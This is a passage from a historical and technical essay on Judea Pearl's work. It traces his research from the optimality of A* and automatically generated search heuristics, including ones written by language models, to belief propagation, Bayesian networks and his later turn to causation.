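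A rival algorithm could delay expanding A, find the route through C and then expand B, which would reveal the road from B to A. Since B is at least 20 km from the goal, A must be at least 19 km from it, so any route through A is at least 22 km long. The rival can then stop without entering the maze, but it has expanded B, which A* skips. Dechter and Pearl proved that, except in some cases involving ties, any rival that skips a node A* must expand has to expand one that A* skips. With heuristics that are merely admissible, no algorithm is optimal in their sense.

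The heuristic on this map is inconsistent because it drops from 20 to 1 over a 1 km road. With a consistent heuristic, A* is optimal, apart from ties. The proof starts with a rival algorithm that is supposedly guaranteed to find the shortest path but skips some node n where f(n) is less than C, the length of that path. Adding a new goal at a distance of h(n) from n, or very slightly more, keeps the heuristic consistent and makes the route through n the shortest. The rival never expands n, so it still returns a path of length C, which contradicts its guarantee.

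This trick doesn't work on the map above. A new goal 1 km beyond A would be 2 km from B, so B's estimate of 20 would be too high, and the rival algorithm has no guarantee in that case.

Because relaxed models always give consistent heuristics, Dechter and Pearl concluded that A* is optimal in most cases of practical interest. They judged optimality only by the nodes an algorithm expands, not by the time spent on each node or by memory, which A* uses heavily.

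Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A**, rechecked these results and extended them to other kinds of cost, such as the width of the narrowest corridor on a robot's route. The theorem for consistent heuristics still held. It assumes that the rival algorithm is deterministic and gets information about the graph only by expanding nodes, a condition Holte and Zilles had spelled out with three colleagues in 2017. An algorithm that could detect the new goal without expanding n might change its behavior.

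One of the 1985 claims was false. Dechter and Pearl claimed that A* is also optimal with admissible but inconsistent heuristics if rival algorithms must find a cheapest path whenever A* does, even when the heuristic overestimates. Holte and Zilles built a rival that meets this condition but skips a node that A* expands. It first finds the cheapest path to one chosen node, then raises that node's estimate if an earlier node on the path implies a higher one. The claim becomes true, under the same assumption about how rivals learn the graph, if they must never return a costlier path than A* does.

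### Giving up the guarantee

*Searching for an Optimal Path in a Tree with Random Costs*, a 1983 paper by Richard Karp and Pearl, examines how much search it can take to guarantee an optimal path. Every node in the tree has two branches, and each branch has cost 1 with probability p and cost 0 otherwise. The task is to find the lowest-cost path from the root to the bottom.

If p is below ½, a node has on average more than one free branch below it, so long free paths are common and the program can find a cheapest path quickly. *Phase Transitions and Backbones of the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem* (2011) describes the same threshold in a more general random tree. The lowest cost grows in proportion to the depth on one side of the threshold and stays constant on the other.

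If p is above ½, any algorithm that guarantees a cheapest path takes exponential time on average, because it has to rule out a huge number of paths that start well. With p = ¾, for example, the cheapest path in a deep tree costs about 0.19 per level, while a path chosen at random costs 0.75. Karp and Pearl instead proposed following one path down, checking its cost at regular intervals and abandoning it for good if the last stretch cost noticeably more than 0.19 per level. This may throw away the best path, but it almost always finds one nearly as good, and the work grows only in proportion to the depth.

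A* allows a similar tradeoff. Dechter and Pearl used the likely remaining cost as the heuristic, which here is 0.19 times the number of levels left. Because this estimate is sometimes too high, A* is no longer guaranteed to find the best path. In a deep enough tree, however, it will almost always return a path within 1% of the best, or within any other chosen margin.

### Programs that find their own heuristics

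In 1989 Jack Mostow and Armand Prieditis built a program called ABSOLVER that did much of what Pearl had proposed. It read a problem in STRIPS notation, deleted conditions or simplified the problem in other ways, and looked for versions it could solve quickly. According to Holte, Schaeffer and Felner, it found effective heuristics for 6 of 13 problems, and five of them were new. One was a simple heuristic for Rubik's Cube. Richard Korf had searched for one without success and concluded that any that existed was probably complicated.

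Another way to improve a relaxed model is to find what is wrong with its solution. *Criticizing Solutions to Relaxed Models Yields Powerful Admissible Heuristics* (Hansson, Mayer and Yung, 1992) did this for the eight-puzzle. If the top row should read 1 2 3 but reads 2 1 3, the Manhattan distance counts one move for each of the two swapped tiles. In the real puzzle the tiles can't pass through each other, so one has to leave the row and come back, which adds two moves. The improved heuristic performed significantly better than any earlier one.

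The bigger advance came from merging positions. In 1994 Joe Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer took the fifteen-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version of the eight-puzzle, and ignored the numbers on some of the tiles, so that positions differing only in those tiles counted as the same. Their program searched this smaller puzzle once, working backwards from the goal, and stored each position's distance from the goal in a table called a pattern database. After that, it could look up its estimates in the table. The program expanded about a hundredth as many nodes as the best earlier programs, but its tables took up almost a gigabyte, and referees rejected the paper three times. In 1997 Korf used pattern databases to find the first optimal solutions to Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions.

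Valtorta's objection is weaker here because the merged puzzle is much smaller than the original and the program searches it only once. Pearl had already made the second point, arguing that one heuristic would serve every instance. Holte, Schaeffer and Felner conclude that Pearl was right about automatic generation but focused too narrowly on relaxation, and that the efficiency came from tables rather than the decomposable models he expected.

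Relaxation did better in automated planning, where a program is given a description of the available actions and must find a sequence that reaches a goal. Geffner explains in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* that most planners of the 2000s kept the conditions for each action but ignored what the action makes false. In the eight-puzzle, a tile would stay on its old cell when it moves, and the cell it enters would still count as empty. Finding the shortest solution to this simplified problem is still hard in general, but finding some solution is quick, so the planner uses that solution's length as its estimate. The consistency proof no longer applies because it requires the optimal cost. These planners therefore find plans quickly but can't guarantee the shortest.

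In Geffner's example with three blocks, the relaxed plan can put block A on C and C on A at the same time. The plan makes no sense, but its length, 3, is the true distance to the goal. Geffner suggests that human gut feelings may be hard to explain for the same reason, which would partly answer Pearl's question about intuition. Bonet and Hansen's *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* describes how a planner can relax a problem whose actions have uncertain effects by assuming it can choose the outcomes.

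Language models can now write heuristics directly. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write several in Python for each type of planning problem and kept the one that did best on training tasks. These heuristics can overestimate. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) avoids this by having the model write only the program that chooses the simplifications. The estimates come from pattern databases, so they are always admissible.

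In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) let the model write any heuristic, provided it also wrote a computer-checked proof that the heuristic is consistent. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and proof for each type of problem. Some of the heuristics closely resemble Pearl's examples. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the heuristic calculates how far each box has to go while ignoring the other boxes, just as the Manhattan distance ignores the other tiles.

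With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner that uses general-purpose heuristics. On 270 tasks from three new types of problem, which the model can't have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. Developing a heuristic took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average.

Much of LeanPlan's lead in the competition tasks came from one type of problem, where it solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Without that type, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191. Scorpion was ahead on four of the ten types, including Sokoban, where Pereira and colleagues think it benefits from partly accounting for how the boxes get in each other's way.

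## How the book was received and how Pearl turned to probability and causation (1984–2026)

Addison-Wesley published *Heuristics* in 1984. Its 382 pages cover the search for a lowest-cost path, for a solution to a problem that splits into subproblems, and for a good move in a game. The book sets out what the methods guarantee, such as whether they always find a solution and whether it is the best one. It also uses models with random costs or values to calculate how much computation the methods need on average. Pearl justified this by calling probability theory "our primary (if not the only) language" for ideas such as "average" and "likely". He also used relaxed models to explain where heuristics come from. He aimed to explain mathematically how easily obtained but unreliable information can be so useful.

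### The reviews

Terry Rankin of the University of Georgia reviewed the book for *AI Magazine* in 1986. Rankin called its view of AI "thoroughly traditional and standard", meaning that it rested on mathematical logic, ordinary probability theory and operations research. Rankin considered the book "clearly worthwhile and even innovative" as a textbook and reference of that kind, and thought its probabilistic analysis of search would be valuable to students and researchers.

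Most of the review is about what this approach leaves out. Rankin complained that Pearl never defined "probability" or "likelihood", so the book sometimes looked like "a formalism in search of an interpretation". The omission does little harm to most of the theorems, where a probability is a stated assumption about a random tree. It matters more when a program uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about which path is best.

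One of Rankin's objections rests on a misunderstanding. In search theory, monotonicity and consistency both describe an estimate that never drops by more than the cost of the moves made. Rankin considered it a major flaw that Pearl treated them as the same property, because logicians were then developing nonmonotonic reasoning, an unrelated idea in which new facts can overturn old conclusions.

Rankin made another objection that looks better in hindsight. He doubted that standard logic and probability could handle counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different), and recommended a probabilistic calculus of causes by the philosopher James Fetzer. Pearl later also decided that probability was not enough, and built his own calculus for causes and counterfactuals.

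Two of the warmest later verdicts on the book come from a volume in Pearl's honor. Nilsson wrote that nobody before Pearl had analyzed heuristics as profitably or in as much detail. Bonet and Hansen call the book a classic and support this by tracing its two main themes, admissible heuristics and the control of search, into later work on planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. A plan must then specify what to do in every situation that might come up. Older methods worked this out for all possible situations, while newer ones, such as LAO*, use an admissible heuristic to skip situations that a good plan would never reach.

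Search is now a small part of Pearl's reputation. *Probabilistic and Causal Inference* (Geffner, Dechter and Halpern, 2021) reprints 17 of his papers: three on search, four on probability and ten on causation. It also includes 17 articles by other researchers, none of which mentions search in its title. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award for "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning".

### Expert systems and the cost of probability

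Pearl had started working on probability well before the book came out. Purcell remembers him discussing how to calculate with uncertainty at a workshop in the summer of 1977. The problem came from expert systems, programs meant to do the work of a doctor or a geologist. Programmers interviewed the expert, wrote what they learned as if-then rules, and attached numbers to show how certain the rules were.

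The numbers were hard to combine. In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl recalled that adding new rules meant undoing old ones, and that a change in a hospital's procedures could require rewriting the whole system. He thought the underlying mistake was modeling the expert instead of the disease.

Probability theory gives rules for combining uncertain evidence, but most AI researchers had given up on it because the calculations were too large. The textbook method starts with a table that gives a probability for every combination of values. For n yes-or-no variables, the table has 2ⁿ entries: 1,024 for 10 variables, about a billion for 30 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. The work grows exponentially, as in exhaustive search.

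Pearl argued in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) that people can't be using such a table. They quickly judge how likely a patient with a certain disease is to develop a complication, but hesitate over the chance that a long list of things are all true. A table would make the second judgment easier, because it requires looking up only one entry, while the first requires adding up an enormous number of entries. People also find it easy to say whether one thing depends on another, even when they are reluctant to put a number on it.

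Pearl got the idea for a faster method from a psychology paper by David Rumelhart on how people read, which he came across in the late 1970s. Recognizing letters helps a reader identify the word, and expecting a certain word helps the reader make out a smudged letter. Rumelhart argued that many processes work on this at once, passing information in both directions. Pearl wrote in 1988 that this reminded him of Bayesian probability, which also allows reasoning both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. The rival methods in expert systems didn't manage both. Pearl set out to pass information in both directions while following the rules of probability.

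### An update in "Reverend Bayes"

In August 1982, Pearl published a solution for trees in a four-page paper, *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. He wrote that many AI researchers had "accepted the myth" that a practical system for uncertain reasoning has to depart from the laws of probability. In his method, every variable has its own small processor, which exchanges messages only with its neighbors in the tree.

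Here is a small example. Flu can cause a fever and a cough, and 10% of patients have flu.

| | With flu | Without flu |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fever | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of cough | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before any examination, the chance of a cough is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. Then a doctor finds that the patient has a fever, and the update goes like this:

1. The fever node sends the flu node two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, which are the chances of a fever with and without flu.
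2. The flu node multiplies them by its current beliefs. That gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for flu and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for no flu. The two are equal, so the chance of flu is now 50%.
3. The flu node sends its new belief to the cough node, which computes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The flu node also sends its new belief to the fever node. If this message were counted as new evidence and the fever node sent its own message again, the two nodes could loop endlessly. A single fever would raise the chance of flu from 50% to 90%, and then higher still.

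To prevent this, Pearl kept the support from above and below a node separate. The belief in each possible value Bᵢ of a variable B is

P(Bᵢ) = α λ(Bᵢ) q(Bᵢ)

where q is the support from the part of the tree above B, λ is the support from the evidence below it, and α scales the results so that they add up to 1. Messages to a parent use only λ, so a parent never hears its own opinion repeated back. A child, in turn, divides its parent's belief by the last message it sent up. In the example, the fever node divides 0.5 by 0.9 and 0.5 by 0.1. The results are in the ratio 1 to 9, which is the original 10% chance of flu.

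Pearl proved that the messages stop after a single pass through the tree and that the final beliefs exactly match those required by probability theory. The method also needs little memory. If every variable has two values and two children, each processor stores 12 numbers, so 100 variables need about 1,200 numbers instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰.

### From trees to Bayesian networks

In a tree, every variable has only one parent, but a fever can have many causes. In 1983 Kim and Pearl extended the method to effects with several causes in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. Pearl had a name for the general structure by 1985. Purcell remembers Pearl asking him that year whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network", and remembers voting for the second because it was more poetic.

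In *Bayesian Networks* (1985), Pearl described a graph with arrows between variables and no cycles of arrows. Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | S₁) × P(x₂ | S₂) × … × P(xₙ | Sₙ)

where Sᵢ stands for the parents of xᵢ. Pearl's example has six variables. If all of them are yes-or-no variables, the network needs 15 probabilities, while a full table needs 63 (the 64th follows because they add up to 1).

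The savings come from leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow represents a claim that some variables are irrelevant to others. Pearl and Azaria Paz found that irrelevance follows much the same laws as separation in a graph. If every path from X to Y goes through Z, then once you know Z, learning X gives you no more information about Y. The rule is slightly more complicated where arrows meet. A program can therefore use the graph to determine what is relevant without using any numbers.

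If two variables are connected by more than one path, messages can circulate forever. One of Pearl's remedies was to reason by cases. The program assumes a value for a variable on the loop, which breaks the loop, then passes messages as before. It repeats this for each possible value and averages the answers, weighted by the probability of each case. This becomes slow when there are many loops. Exact calculation in arbitrary networks is now known to be NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is always fast.

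Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* brought this work together. Charniak (1991) called it the best summary of the method but added that the ideas were "a product of many hands". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that at the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in 1985, people who shared Pearl's outlook seemed to be outside the mainstream of AI.

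### Why probability was not enough

In the 1980s Pearl treated causes largely as an aid to computation. A hidden cause, such as a disease, makes its symptoms independent of each other once its value is known, which keeps the network simple. In the 1985 paper he conjectured that this is why people look for causes so relentlessly.

Pearl's 1986 paper describes a bell that rings if any of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, a network that follows the causes has ten arrows, one from each coin to the bell. A network built by starting with the bell and adding the coins one by one needs 55, because knowing that the bell rang makes the coins informative about each other. If it rang and the first nine coins are tails, the tenth must be heads. Both networks describe the same probabilities, and Pearl attributed people's preference for the first to their habit of ordering events by time and cause.

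Pearl later decided that causes were more fundamental than probability. He told Peterman that he had been "extremely sure" that probability was sufficient for human reasoning, and that he was wrong. He changed his mind partly because experts always drew arrows from causes to effects, and gave poor judgments when asked for the reverse. Causal relationships also stay the same when something else changes. If a new car model has its charger in a different place, a program that diagnoses faults needs a change in only one part of its network, as long as the arrows run from causes to effects.

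In the flu example, the probabilities alone don't determine the effect of an intervention. If a doctor finds that a patient has no fever, the chance of flu falls from 10% to about 1%. If everyone takes a drug that prevents fever, nobody has a fever, but 10% still have flu. A network with an arrow from fever to flu could reproduce all the original probabilities and still wrongly predict that the drug would reduce the share of people with flu to about 1%.

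Pearl now distinguishes three levels of questions: what we can infer from an observation, what an action would do, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Answering a question at one level requires assumptions from that level or a higher one, so we can't learn what an action would do from passive observation alone. In *Causality* (2000), he described probabilities as surface phenomena of an underlying causal machinery.

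In the 2026 interview, Pearl applied this to language models. He said they can answer causal questions because they summarize what people have worked out and written down, and he doubted they would lead to human-level intelligence on their own. His test is to give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run experiments, and see what it discovers without access to human articles. Discoveries by models trained on human writing don't meet this test, because the training data includes the material Pearl wants to withhold. When Peterman suggested that robots could run experiments and feed the results to a language model, Pearl agreed that this might supply part of what is missing.

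### Did search lead to the later work?

The clearest link between *Heuristics* and Pearl's work on probability is his question about human intuition. In the book's preface, he marveled at how much people achieve with unreliable information. Two years later, he argued that because people make judgments so quickly, reasoning with probability could not require enormous tables. Both statements were written at the time, so the link doesn't depend on his memory.

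A second link is the use of structure to make hard problems easy. In *The Anatomy of Easy Problems*, Dechter and Pearl (1985) studied constraint problems, such as coloring a map so that neighboring regions have different colors. They drew a graph connecting the variables that restrict each other. If the graph is a tree, a program can solve the problem without undoing any choices, in about nk² steps for n variables with k possible values each.

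For harder problems, they used Pearl's idea of relaxed models. The program deletes constraints until a tree remains, counts how many solutions each choice leaves in the easier problem, and tries the most promising choice first. In tests on random problems, this typically reduced the number of backtracks from about 50 to three or fewer. But computing this advice often took more work than it saved, so they also tried weaker advice from smaller trees.

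They also suggested fixing the values of a few variables to break all the loops, then solving the remaining tree for each combination of those values. Suppose a map has 20 regions and three colors, and fixing the colors of three regions breaks every loop. The program has to solve at most 27 trees, which takes about 5,000 steps, while there are 3.5 billion ways to color the map. Pearl described the same method, reasoning by cases, for Bayesian networks that year.

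The counting method uses the same calculation as the upward messages in "Reverend Bayes", but replaces the probabilities with a 1 for each allowed pair of values and a 0 for each forbidden pair. "Reverend Bayes" came three years earlier, so the idea may have come to search from probability.

Probability is a weaker link between Pearl's search work and his work on Bayesian networks than it seems. In his work on game trees and his paper with Karp, probabilities describe the problems a program might be given, and the program can run without them. In a Bayesian network, the program uses the probabilities to draw conclusions. Pearl's earlier experience with the mathematics must still have helped. The research communities also overlapped. ML Anthology's list of papers from *UAI 1985*, the conference Horvitz remembered, includes two on the problems of minimax alongside Pearl's paper on probabilistic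 reasoning.

Other evidence suggests a break with search. Pearl told Peterman that he worked on the mathematics of search until he got "sick and tired of search". He was recalling this some four decades later, and his papers show a more gradual change, since he was still publishing on A* with Dechter three years after "Reverend Bayes". But none of the nine references in "Reverend Bayes" is about heuristic search. They cover Rumelhart's work on reading, a speech-recognition system called HEARSAY whose modules worked without central control, and work on expert systems and legal reasoning. Some of the names are still familiar from search research. Hart and Nilsson, two of the inventors of A*, had also worked on probabilistic rules for expert systems, and Gaschnig had helped build an expert system for mineral exploration.

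Pearl's interest in decisions under uncertainty may also be older than his work on search. He recalled in 2016 that he became interested in decision theory as soon as he reached UCLA in 1969, and that it took him ten years to get to automated decision making. Purcell remembered books on decision analysis in Pearl's early seminars, which supports this account. The early interest could have led to both his work on search and his work on probability, which would explain much of the resemblance between them even if neither led to the other.
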